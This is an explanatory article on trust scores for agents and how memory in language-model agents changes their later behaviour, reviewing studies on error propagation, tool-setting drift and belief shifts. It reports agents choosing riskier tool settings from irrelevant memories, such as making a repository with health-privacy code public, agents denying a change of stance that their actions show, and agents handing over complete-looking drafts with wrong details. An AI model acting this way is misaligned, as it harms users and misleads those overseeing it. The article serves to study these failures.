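# Trusting AI agents that remember: how past interactions change future behaviour

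## What does a trust score assume about an agent, and what does memory change?

In computer science, a trust model uses records of an agent's past conduct to predict its future conduct. An agent here is anything that acts with some independence for itself or for an owner, such as a seller on an auction site, a node in a file-sharing network, or a program built on a large language model that places orders, answers customers or writes code. The prediction is usually a single number, the trust score, which estimates the probability that the agent will behave well next time. People and programs use the score to decide whom to buy from, whose data to accept, or how much to hand over without checking.

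*A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) dates the earliest computational models of trust to the 1990s. Many of the best-known models took online markets as their example. Language-model agents can keep notes, transcripts and examples from earlier dealings and use them in their next decisions, a complication that much of this work set aside. An agent's history therefore shows how it behaves but also influences what it does next, and that influence can make a score based on past behaviour wrong.

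### What goes into a trust score

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, define trust as one agent's subjective probability that another will carry out a particular action, judged before the first agent can monitor the action and when the result matters to the first agent. Their model draws on four kinds of evidence, any of which a buyer could use to choose a seller.

The buyer's own purchases are the most direct evidence. After each one, the buyer rates the seller on price, quality and delivery, from −1 to +1, and recent ratings weigh more. A buyer with little experience of its own can ask acquaintances for witness reports, and they either pass on their ratings or refer it to somebody else who may have some. The seller's role is cruder evidence but easier to get. For example, one rule might be that ordinary sellers deliver slightly worse goods than they promise, with a low weight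 of 0.3, and another that a government seller delivers what it promised, with a weight of 0.9. The seller can also present certificates, which are ratings from former customers that it cannot alter, like a job applicant's references. Because the seller chooses which ones to show, Huynh and colleagues assume that they probably overestimate its performance.

Witnesses can be wrong or can lie, and Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, designed their model with inaccurate reports in mind. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other and making some honest sales first. The sale fell through only because the buyer grew suspicious.

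### The beta reputation score

The standard way to turn a record into a number is the beta reputation score, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed. It uses only the number of good outcomes, r, and the number of bad ones, s.

An agent behaves well with some unknown probability p. The starting assumption, called a uniform prior, is that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the probability of a particular sequence of r good and s bad outcomes is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, because each good outcome contributes a factor of p and each bad one a factor of 1 − p. Bayes' rule weights each value of p by this probability, which gives a curve over the values of p proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Curves of this shape belong to the family of beta distributions, hence the name.

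The trust score is the average value of p under that curve:

score = ∫ p · pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For whole numbers a and b, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ from 0 to 1 equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Putting that in twice gives

score = [(r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)!] ÷ [r! s! / (r + s + 1)!] = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

An agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. That is below its raw success rate of 0.8 because the uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. An agent with no record scores 1/2. As the record grows, the two imaginary outcomes matter less and the score approaches the raw rate.

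A single trust score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) compares one good outcome in two dealings with 100 good outcomes in 200. Both records give a score of 0.5, but the probability distribution for the agent's chance of a good outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.22 for the short record and about 0.035 for the long one. Many trust models therefore report a measure of certainty alongside the score.

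To combine reports from several raters, the model adds up their good and bad outcomes and applies the same formula to the totals. The raters can report in any order and need only be independent, so that nobody's experience counts twice. This simplicity has kept the method in use. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (Gholami, Torkzaban and Baras, 2021) uses it to decide how far to rely on each device in a network that trains a shared model, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) still reviews it among the main ways of combining ratings.

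### The assumption of one fixed probability

The derivation used a single p for the whole record. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) state that this means each agent has one fixed probability of success, and every interaction is a fresh draw from it. Each interaction is like a toss of the same biased coin. Such an agent is stationary, meaning that its probability of good conduct does not change over time or from one partner to another.

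The order of outcomes then carries no information. An agent that behaves badly twice and then well eight times scores 0.75, and so does an agent that behaves well eight times and then badly twice, although most people would rather deal with the first. The partner's identity doesn't matter either. Suppose one rater reports five good outcomes out of five and another reports three out of five. Their separate scores are 0.86 and 0.57, and the pooled score is again 0.75. Pooling is right if the agent behaves like a biased coin, because the difference between the raters is then luck, but if the agent treats the two raters differently, 0.75 doesn't describe its conduct toward either of them.

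Wang and colleagues are unusually explicit in assuming that each agent has a fixed type, that it treats all participants alike, and that its trustworthiness does not depend on the rewards or sanctions it may receive. The assumption is fair for the impartial service provider they have in mind, since a server that drops 2% of requests probably drops them for everybody.

This assumption fits other cases less well, as the people who built these models knew. ElSalamouny and colleagues call it a serious limitation and give the example of an agent that switches between a normal mode and a do-not-disturb mode. Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor that makes older ratings count for less, which allows for change over time but not for differences between partners. In the simulation that Huynh and colleagues used to test FIRE, service got worse with the distance between provider and customer, so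 the same provider deserved different scores from different customers. Customers who used FIRE gained about 40% more than those who used SPORAS, an older model that treats all ratings alike. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater weight FIRE gives to a customer's own experience. But distance was fixed for each pair of agents, and customers could not change it by behaving better or worse.

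Jøsang and Ismail justify reputation partly on the grounds that an agent has a reason to behave well if it expects others to hear about its behaviour. This argument assumes that agents respond to their raters, while the formula describes agents who do not. The inconsistency may be tolerable in an auction market, since most sellers deal with most buyers once and remember little about them. It matters more when an agent writes down every dealing and reads its notes before the next one.

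### Fixed weights and a changing memory state

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what could come next. Its weights, the numerical settings that training produced, normally stay the same while it is in use. If the model receives the same input twice, it assigns nearly the same probabilities to each possible reply, though the reply it samples may differ. So the model behaves much like the biased coin as long as the input stays the same.

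For an agent the input rarely stays the same. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the agent's action at time t as

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q),

where π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing, with the language model at its core. Q is the task and oₜ is what the agent currently observes. The remaining term, mₜ, is whatever the agent has just pulled out of its memory state. The memory state is everything carried over from earlier interactions that the agent can read when it acts. Hu and colleagues describe three operations on it. Formation picks out what to keep from new experience; evolution merges entries, settles conflicts between them and throws some away; retrieval selects the entries that bear on the present situation. None of these touches the weights. Yet they change mₜ, and with it the probability of each action. Researchers call this in-context learning: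 a change in a model's behaviour that comes from material in its input. The fixed-probability assumption can thus be nearly true of the model and false of the agent.

The memory state takes several forms, and most working agents combine them. The simplest is the transcript of the interaction so far, which sits in the context window, the text that the model can read at once. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) reports that these windows have grown from a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in early models to more than a million now, but that a model with a large window may not use its contents correctly. Saved notes sit outside the model in a file or database and remain after a session ends. Summaries shorten long records, so a person or program has to decide which details to leave out. Retrieved examples are stored cases from earlier work that a search brings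 back when a new task resembles them.

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says that a system with memory has to decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve contradictions and what to delete. A long context window or a search tool does not meet this definition on its own. The paper also describes systems whose weights are not fixed, or which store what they learn in small add-on modules trained inside the model. Such memory is harder to inspect and correct. The experiments on repeated games mostly leave the weights unchanged, which makes the results easier to interpret, because when the same model behaves differently with a different history, the history is the likely cause.

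### One event as evidence and as cause

Suppose an agent buys gloves and syringes for a chain of clinics. It normally pays as soon as an invoice arrives, before anyone has counted the boxes. One supplier has filled ten of its orders and was paid on time for eight, so the supplier's score for the agent is 0.75. On the eleventh order, the supplier sends 80 boxes, bills for 100 and refuses to correct the bill. The agent withholds payment and saves a note: "Order 11 arrived short. Supplier refused to correct the bill. Count the boxes before paying."

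The supplier enters a late payment. The record is now 8 good and 3 bad, and the score drops to 9/13, or 0.69. When the twelfth order comes, the agent retrieves its note, waits for somebody to count the boxes, and pays late again. The score falls to 9/14, about 0.64. The second late payment followed from the note about the first dispute, which began with the supplier's own short delivery. In a trust model, however, the two late payments would count as independent events with the same probability, and as a sign that this buyer is less reliable than it had seemed.

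The late payments are still real evidence that this agent withholds money from a supplier who has cheated it. Other suppliers might like to know that, and an honest one might even find it reassuring. But the late payments are little help in predicting how the agent will treat a supplier who ships full boxes, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases. If the note is deleted just before order 12, the agent goes back to paying on the invoice, but the supplier's record and the score based on it stay the same.

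People hold grudges too, and trust models have always had to deal with this, so some of what applies to language-model agents also applies to human traders. The difference is mostly practical, because an experimenter can replace an agent's memories and rerun the same interaction, which is impossible with a person. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same open model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They replaced the history that the players could see with invented records of cooperation, keeping the text the same length, and cooperation rose substantially. The games were artificial, but the intervention isolates the content of the record as a cause of later behaviour, which correlations in a ledger could not do.

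### Reciprocity, drift and shaping

A description of an agent therefore has to account for its history. A response rule does this by giving the probability of each next action, given what has happened so far. For example, the purchasing agent's rule might be to pay at once unless its notes mention a short delivery from this supplier. A stationary agent is the special case in which the probabilities don't depend on what has happened.

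Behaviour can change with history for different reasons. Reciprocity is the part of an agent's choice that depends on what its partner did before. The purchasing agent delays payment to the supplier that cheated it and pays everybody else on time. If it records that full boxes have started to arrive, it may pay that supplier faster again. Drift is a lasting, unintended change that builds up with use. Suppose the agent condenses its notes once a month and loses a few details each time, until a note about one short order has become a general remark that suppliers ship short. The agent now pays all suppliers late, including those it has never dealt with. Shaping occurs when a partner chooses its own conduct to change how the agent will behave later. A supplier might fill thirty small orders perfectly so that the agent will record that its boxes need no counting, and then send a large order short.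 The eBay sellers who began with honest sales did much the same to human buyers.

Introducing a new partner helps distinguish reciprocity from drift. Reciprocity toward one supplier should have little effect on how the agent treats a stranger, while drift carries over to the new relationship. Shaping is harder to detect because it often works through the agent's ordinary reciprocity. The agent's record of the thirty good orders looks the same whether the supplier was honest or was a swindler building trust, so telling them apart requires evidence of the supplier's plans.

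Reciprocity is also easy to confuse with persistence, the part of an agent's choice that depends on its own past actions. If two parties have cooperated in every round so far, an observer can't tell whether each is responding to the other or only repeating itself until one of them stops cooperating.

### Three games that the experiments use

Most experiments on these questions use small games from economics, because a game gives every choice a payoff and a clear label. The players usually play many rounds together. The history length is the number of past rounds an agent can see when it chooses.

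In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are commonly used payoffs, with player A's first in each pair:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 rather than 3 if B cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if B defects), and the same holds for B. If both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and B cooperates until A first defects, then always defects. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 3/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is 1/2 or more. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.99, so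 their players had good reason to consider later rounds.

Tit-for-tat, a famous response rule for this game, is to cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move. Over ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates, an agent following this rule cooperates ten times and earns a beta score of 11/12, or 0.92. Over ten rounds with a partner who always defects, an agent following the same rule cooperates once and scores 2/12, or 0.17.

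In a common version of the trust game, the first player receives 10 units and decides how many to send to the second. The experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the second player decides how much to give back. If the first sends everything and the second returns half of the 30, each ends up with 15. In a single round, a second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who expects this sends nothing. The amount sent serves as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness, so this is the game closest to what a trust score is meant to measure. In Liu and colleagues' version, the models' average rewards were about 10 when they always cooperated and about 4 when they almost never did.

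The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player decides whether to put a stake into a common pot. The experimenter then multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Liu and colleagues report average rewards of 1.5 with full cooperation and 1.0 with none. Three players with a stake of 1 each and a multiplier of 1.5 would produce those figures. Each unit a player contributes returns only 0.5 to that player, so keeping it always yields more. A player who holds back while the other two contribute ends the round with 2.0 instead of 1.5. Reciprocity is also less precise than it is between two players, because a player who withholds a stake in response to one free-rider also withholds it from the honest contributor.

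## How do stored notes and past examples change what an agent does later?

A single note changed how the purchasing agent paid one supplier. An agent in regular use may build up thousands of records, many of them copies of its own earlier output, and its developers have to decide which ones it keeps. Their decision can greatly affect how well the agent does later tasks. In one experiment, an agent solved 13% of its tasks when it stored all its work and 39% when it stored only work that had turned out to be correct.

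### How an agent comes to copy itself

Take an agent that answers clinicians' questions about patient records. When a question arrives, a separate neural network, the embedding model, converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The agent's software compares the new vector with those of the questions in memory, usually by their cosine similarity,

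cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software picks the few stored questions with the highest similarity and puts them into the model's input, along with the answers the agent gave at the time. The model treats them as worked examples and answers the new question. If the software then saves the new question and answer, they become one more example for a later search to find.

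The search compares only the questions, so it can return a wrong answer at the top of the list. The model may have no way to detect the error.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this cycle in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records. It worked through 2,392 questions and retrieved four old cases for each. AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds. It worked through 2,000 traffic scenes and retrieved one old case for each. The CIC-IoT Agent examines network traffic data and identifies the type of attack, if any. It worked through 1,200 cases and retrieved three old ones for each.

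For every task, Xiong and colleagues measured how closely the new input and output each resembled those in the retrieved example. They used a plagiarism detector to compare EHRAgent's code. Outputs were more alike when inputs were more alike, a pattern they call experience-following. AgentDriver showed the same pattern when run on two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar questions often have similar correct answers. But experiments that changed only the old answers show that their content does affect the new ones. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the stored outputs that AgentDriver retrieved with the correct paths, its performance improved at once. When they added random errors to a fixed set of initial examples, the agent's performance dropped within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new in that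 time.

### Storing everything or storing what worked

In their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues started each agent with 100 to 180 examples and compared four rules for adding to them. The figures show the percentage of tasks the agent got right over the whole run.

| What the agent adds to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
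| Output that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Output that matches the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. The third, the CIC-IoT Agent, hardly changed, with a difference of three cases out of 1,200. All three did best when they stored only output that passed a check against the known answer. AgentDriver's predictions never match the recorded path exactly, so a predicted path passed if its error was small enough.

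Xiong and colleagues used the known answers to stand in for a careful human checker. An agent at work rarely has an answer key, so the row for approval by a language model is closer to what a developer could use in practice, and its results are mixed. EHRAgent nearly doubled its accuracy, although the check was only the model's own signal that it had finished the task. AgentDriver had a separate judge that rated each path as good or bad, but it still did worse than with its original examples alone.

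The harm from bad records can grow. If the agent retrieves a wrong answer, imitates it and stores the result, the memory then contains two wrong answers instead of one, and a later search is more likely to find one of them. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. They tested for it by comparing AgentDriver with a version that retrieved the same cases, but always with the correct paths. When the agent stored everything, or everything the judge approved, the gap between the two widened over the run. Under strict checking the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent had overtaken the version with correct examples.

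A small calculation shows why a few errors at the start can matter. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong when it retrieves a correct example, and 70% wrong when it retrieves a wrong one. If a fraction x of the records is wrong and the agent retrieves one at random, its error rate is 0.1 + 0.6x. With only correct records in memory, it fails 10% of the time. If it stores everything, the share of wrong records gradually approaches the error rate, and the process settles where

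x = 0.1 + 0.6x, so that x = 0.25.

If a judge accepts all the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the error rate settles near 15% instead. These numbers are invented, and real retrieval isn't random. But a trust score based on this agent's early work would reflect a failure rate near 10%, and that work would give no sign of the later rise.

Deleting records can help if the developer knows which ones to delete. One rule that Xiong and colleagues tried deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times with poor results on average. When results were scored against known answers, this rule raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model's judgments caused good examples to be deleted too.

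Some of the records this rule removed came from tasks that looked much like later ones but whose answers did not apply to them, a problem Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. Developers cannot fully prevent this by checking answers, because a correct answer to one question can still be a poor guide to a similar one.

### How a wrong lesson can survive its deletion

An agent can store a record of what happened or a lesson drawn from it. A lesson is shorter and easier to apply, but it may be wrong even when every record behind it is accurate.

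In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent's mistakes can persist through what they call error reproduction. A wrong lesson changes what the agent does, its actions produce new records, and the agent draws the same wrong lesson from them. This differs from error propagation, in which the agent retrieves a stored error and uses it again.

Suppose the purchasing agent notices that two orders it placed on a Friday arrived late, and writes a rule that this supplier is punctual only with Monday orders. From then on it orders only on Mondays, and most of the boxes arrive on time. The clinic manager sees that the rule has no basis and deletes it. But the order records remain, and the recent ones are all for Monday orders, most of which arrived on time. The next time the agent summarises its records, it may well write the same rule again, because the rule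 kept it from placing any Friday orders that could have proved it wrong.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose that agents keep records of past tasks but not the lessons drawn from them. Their system, Anti-Persistence, stores the steps and outcome of each task. For a new task, it retrieves similar cases and either passes them to the model unchanged or has the model write guidance from them. The guidance can extract a pattern from successes, lay out a plan, or warn against earlier mistakes. The system chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and it discards any guidance after the task.

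Anti-Persistence was tested on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), using three open models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B). Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds and was tested on separate tasks after each round. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment, Anti-Persistence succeeded 59.9% of the time after the last round, compared with 53.5% for agents that only retrieved old records, 49.0% for agents that retrieved stored lessons and 49.3% for agents that used both.

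These systems differ in several ways, so a narrower comparison is more informative. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested variants of their own system that wrote guidance for each task and then either discarded it or kept it for later tasks. Reusing old guidance clearly hurt Llama-4-Scout, whose success rate in ALFWorld was 26.7% when guidance was kept and 54.7% when it was discarded. In WebShop, the rates were 34.0% and 46.3%. Qwen3-Coder-Next also did better when guidance was discarded, but by only 3.3 percentage points in ALFWorld and 6.7 in WebShop.

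Agents still did better with memory than without it in most of these tests, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. ReAct, a standard agent design that carries nothing over from one task to the next, averaged about 41%. Agents with stored lessons beat it in all nine combinations. The results support preferring accurate records to the conclusions an agent has drawn from them.

The evidence that wrong lessons lead to more wrong lessons is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a lesson as suspect if agents that had retrieved it succeeded less often than agents that had not. They then traced which lessons the agent had retrieved when it produced the records behind each new lesson. In most of the six settings, new lessons that traced back to a suspect lesson were suspect more often than other new lessons, by as much as 55 percentage points in one setting. But an agent may retrieve certain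 lessons mainly when a task is hard, in which case both the old lesson and the new one will look bad even if neither caused a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data show an association and cannot establish a cause.

Another experiment tested lessons directly by giving Qwen3-Coder-Next correct or incorrect ones on 30 tasks that involved operating everyday apps. It succeeded on 23% of tasks without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The correct lessons clearly helped, but the harm from incorrect ones amounted to only about one task out of 30. The experiment lasted a single round, so it couldn't show whether the incorrect lessons would have come back after deletion.

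### Memories that have nothing to do with the task

Xiong and colleagues' agents copied records of tasks that at least resembled the current one. Memories can also affect unrelated tasks. Many agents act by calling tools, which are programs the model starts by writing a structured request. The request includes values for the tool's settings, or parameters, such as whether a new code repository should be private or public. Users often don't check these values before the tool runs.

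*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's personal preferences change the tool settings an agent chooses in unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the agent's memory includes the user's habit of skimming novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The merge tool can validate the data quickly or comprehensively, and the user's reading habit is no reason to choose the quick option.

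Dabas and colleagues built 105 such scenarios. The memories expressed impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, tolerance of risk or a preference for acting without approval, and the tasks came from seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each model did each task with no memories, with neutral personal memories of similar length and form, and with memories that expressed the trait. The neutral memories were needed because any extra text might change a model's choices. The researchers measured how often critical parameters moved from their value without memory to a worse one. Across the eight models, the rates were between 5% and 12% with neutral memories and between 38% and 83% with trait memories.

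The rates show how badly a model can go wrong, but they don't indicate how often this happens to real users, because Dabas and colleagues searched for bad cases. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the scenarios and rework them over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and they call the result a worst-case stress test. An earlier abstract of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026, reports increases of up to 3.6 points on a five-point scale, as scored by a judge. The later version measures drift more objectively, by counting parameter changes with fixed rules, but it selects scenarios the same way.

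The effect might have come from words the memories shared with the tools, since the model that wrote the memories had also seen the tools. Dabas and colleagues therefore moved each set of memories to a different scenario that shared no such terms with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. Shared vocabulary evidently accounts for much of the problem in some models, though the problem can occur without it.

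The effect also persisted in three common memory programs, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem, which automatically select what to save from a conversation. These programs often saved a preference without its personal context, so a remark about how somebody likes to travel could reach the model as a general instruction to save money, with nothing to show where it came from.

Real tools have similar weak points. Dabas and colleagues scanned the descriptions of 6,062 tools in a public registry for parameters that a personal trait might influence, and flagged 608. They then tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, again searching for memories that would produce drift, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case the model made a repository public although it contained code covered by health-privacy law. They ran the tests on copies of the tool descriptions,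 so no actual repository was exposed.

"Drift" describes these results only loosely. The change is unintended and lasts as long as the memories do, but it needn't build up gradually, since a small share of trait memories among neutral ones could produce nearly the full effect. An agent may behave differently for two users from the first day because they have told it different things about themselves, so one user's experience may be a poor guide for the other.

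### What happens inside the model

Dabas and colleagues also examined how the memories had this effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model whose internal values they could read. They wrote the start of each tool request themselves and stopped just before a critical parameter, so that the next text the model produced would be that parameter's value. They could then study the model's state at that point.

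A language model represents its input as long vectors of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers first told the model outright to follow a trait, such as thrift, in all its tool calls, and recorded the activations. They did the same with an instruction to follow the opposite trait. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction v that corresponds to the explicit instruction. They then measured how far the memories moved the activations in that direction:

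movement = (a_memory − a_none) · v / |v|,

where a_memory and a_none are the activations with and without memories. For all five traits, the trait memories moved the activations further along v than the neutral ones did. A story about bargain hunting on holiday thus had an effect inside the model similar to that of an order to be cheap at work.

To test whether this similarity was just a by-product of something else, the researchers took 66 scenarios where the memories had led the model to a worse setting and pushed the activations the opposite way just before the choice. The model returned to the correct value in 49 of them (74%). They estimated the direction for each scenario from the other scenarios, so it could not simply have encoded the right answer to that one case. The result is good evidence that the direction has a causal role, at least in this model.

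A second influence appeared in the model's attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece of text. When trait memories were present, the model gave more weight to them and less to the request and the tool's description. Memories that shared words with the parameter received the most weight. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the excess drift from 33 to 24 percentage points, so most of the effect remained.

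### How far defences help

The simplest defence is to instruct the model to judge whether each memory is relevant and ignore those that are not. This lowered GPT-5.4's rate of choosing worse settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% when the memories were neutral. The model kept using irrelevant preferences despite the instruction.

Dabas and colleagues had more success with a filter, a small separate model that removes irrelevant memories before the main model sees them. It removed every harmful memory in their benchmark, but this was an easy test because they kept the personal memories and the professional tasks strictly apart. They also tried it on 50 cases in which relevance was less obvious. For example, if a user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues against eating meat, that matters for planning the user's meals. In these cases, the filter kept only 61% of the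 relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

### What changes over many sessions

An agent that works for months faces problems beyond those that can appear within a single task, because its software keeps adding to its memory and rewriting it. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of failure. Compression failures occur when the agent loses details by summarising. Interference occurs when a fact is still in memory but similar entries crowd it out of the search results. Revision failures occur when the agent keeps using a fact that has since changed. Maintenance failures follow work on the agent itself, such as replacing the model that manages its notes.

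Zhu and colleagues generated series of 50 work sessions, with about 122,000 tokens per series, and planted facts such as budgets and project decisions in them. They asked about the facts at ten points between session 8 and session 50. The results below are for four of their ten memory designs, all running on GPT-6 Luna. The columns for facts lost and outdated answers show percentages, and the other two show percentage points. A negative number is an improvement.

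| Memory design | Facts lost by session 50 | Accuracy lost to interference | Outdated answers | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full history | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Running summary | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Repeatedly merged notes | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| Notes the agent manages itself | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Keeping the whole history avoids losing facts, but it leaves old versions beside new ones, and the search often returns the wrong one. Merging the notes usually preserves the latest value of anything that changes, but loses almost everything else. Changing the model did no further harm to this design, presumably because merging had already removed most of the facts.

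When an agent manages its own notes, how much it forgets depends heavily on the model. Such agents lost 76% of the facts with GPT-4o-mini, 9% with GPT-6 Luna and 1% with Claude Haiku 5.5. With Claude Haiku 5.5, losses on the other three measures were also 4% or less. Decline over 50 sessions is therefore avoidable, at least for simple facts. It is harder to avoid for questions that depend on the whole sequence of changes, such as how often a value has changed. Zhu and colleagues found errors on these questions even when the model could read the full history.

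Most of the test questions named the fact the agent had to recall. When the agent was instead given a task that depended on the fact, such as writing an email to the user's gym, its accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. When it failed, it usually wrote a draft that looked complete but had a missing or wrong detail. It asked the user in only a minority of the failures. Someone who rated the drafts on how they looked would notice few of these errors.

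Zhu and colleagues measured recall, but a failure of recall can easily change how an agent acts. If the purchasing agent has recorded that a supplier ships short and that the supplier has since fixed this, a revision failure will make the agent keep paying late, which the supplier would take for a grudge. Interference might instead lead the agent to retrieve a note about a different supplier and penalise a company that has never sent a short box. These errors are separate from the effects of a partner's real cooperation or betrayal, but an outsider who sees only late payments can't tell a considered response from a retrieval error.

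### Opinions that move with reading and conversation

What an agent reads can also change the positions it takes. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses "belief" to mean two observable behaviours, how a model answers a question about its position and which action it chooses through a tool. A belief shift is a change in the probabilities of these responses after the model reads some material c. For a stated answer y to a question x, the probability changes from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c). The material may come from someone trying to persuade the model or from ordinary reading and research.

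In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng, one of the researchers, reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after being given 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. The texts were in the model's input, and its weights stayed the same. Models shifted towards the politics of the texts they were given, whether conservative or progressive, so the changes were more than random variation. More capable models often shifted further.

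Geng also reports that an agent's statements and actions could diverge. An agent might deny that its position had changed while its choice of tools or division of resources implied that it had. Checking for drift by asking an agent about its views could therefore miss a change in its behaviour. Geng suggests that longer inputs and memory mechanisms will strengthen these shifts. That is plausible, but the experiments followed models through one period of reading or conversation, and an agent that saved only a short summary might carry over much less.

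### Figures for long deployments

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives figures that appear to show how often agents in actual use change over months. In systems that have drifted, success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% and people have to step in about three times as often. The first detectable drift comes after a median of 73 interactions. Rath tracks drift with a stability index that combines twelve measures, including the consistency of answers, the choice of tools and agreement between agents.

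All these figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The discussion could mislead readers into thinking the workflows were real, because it refers to data from financial services and to observation over 18 months. According to the methods section, those 18 months are simulated time.

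Rath's paper simulates what would happen if agents changed in an assumed way, but it doesn't compare the simulation with a real system to check that they do. The 42% relative fall in success is therefore a projection, not an observed failure rate for deployed agents. The paper's estimates for remedies, such as a 70% reduction in drift from reminding agents of examples of their early behaviour, have the same limitation. Rath's suggestion that agents amplify their own habits by rereading their output is reasonable and agrees with what Xiong and colleagues found. The other experiments used benchmarks or generated histories, so how often agents drift in ordinary use remains unknown.

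### Telling drift from useful learning

Stored records can improve an agent's behaviour as well as harm it, and the size of the change doesn't indicate which has happened. Compared with a fixed memory, EHRAgent improved by 22 percentage points when it stored verified answers and declined by 4 when it stored everything. A trust model based on a constant success rate would therefore have been less accurate for the agent that improved.

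*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) classifies changes in the opinions of people who talk to an assistant over many sessions by what caused them. It calls a change revision if the user changed their mind after new evidence, and drift if nothing new came up and the user shifted because the model kept nudging them. The benchmark contains 2,400 series of 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions the user meets new evidence, in some the user contradicts an earlier statement, and in others there is only an opportunity for the model to nudge the user. Human annotators recorded the user's position after each session, along with any new facts.

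The benchmark mainly tests whether a model keeps track of a user's changing views, so it is indirect evidence about changes in the agent. The seven models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The main result is still relevant. Models that adapted strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed legitimate changes of mind. The memory filter that Dabas and colleagues tested had the same difficulty, since it kept out most irrelevant memories but also many relevant ones.

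The distinction also applies to agents when we ask what evidence supports a change in behaviour and which cases that evidence covers. A note about one supplier's short delivery is a good reason to count that supplier's boxes, but not every supplier's. A developer can check which cases the note affects by removing it and presenting the same orders again, from this supplier and from others. Removing the note should change only how the agent treats the supplier it mentions.

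Some cases will remain unclear. If two suppliers deliver short, counting every supplier's boxes could be an overreaction or a sensible precaution, depending on how often the others deliver short. The agent can find out only by counting some of their boxes. If it always pays the invoice without counting, it will never have the records to show whether it should have counted.
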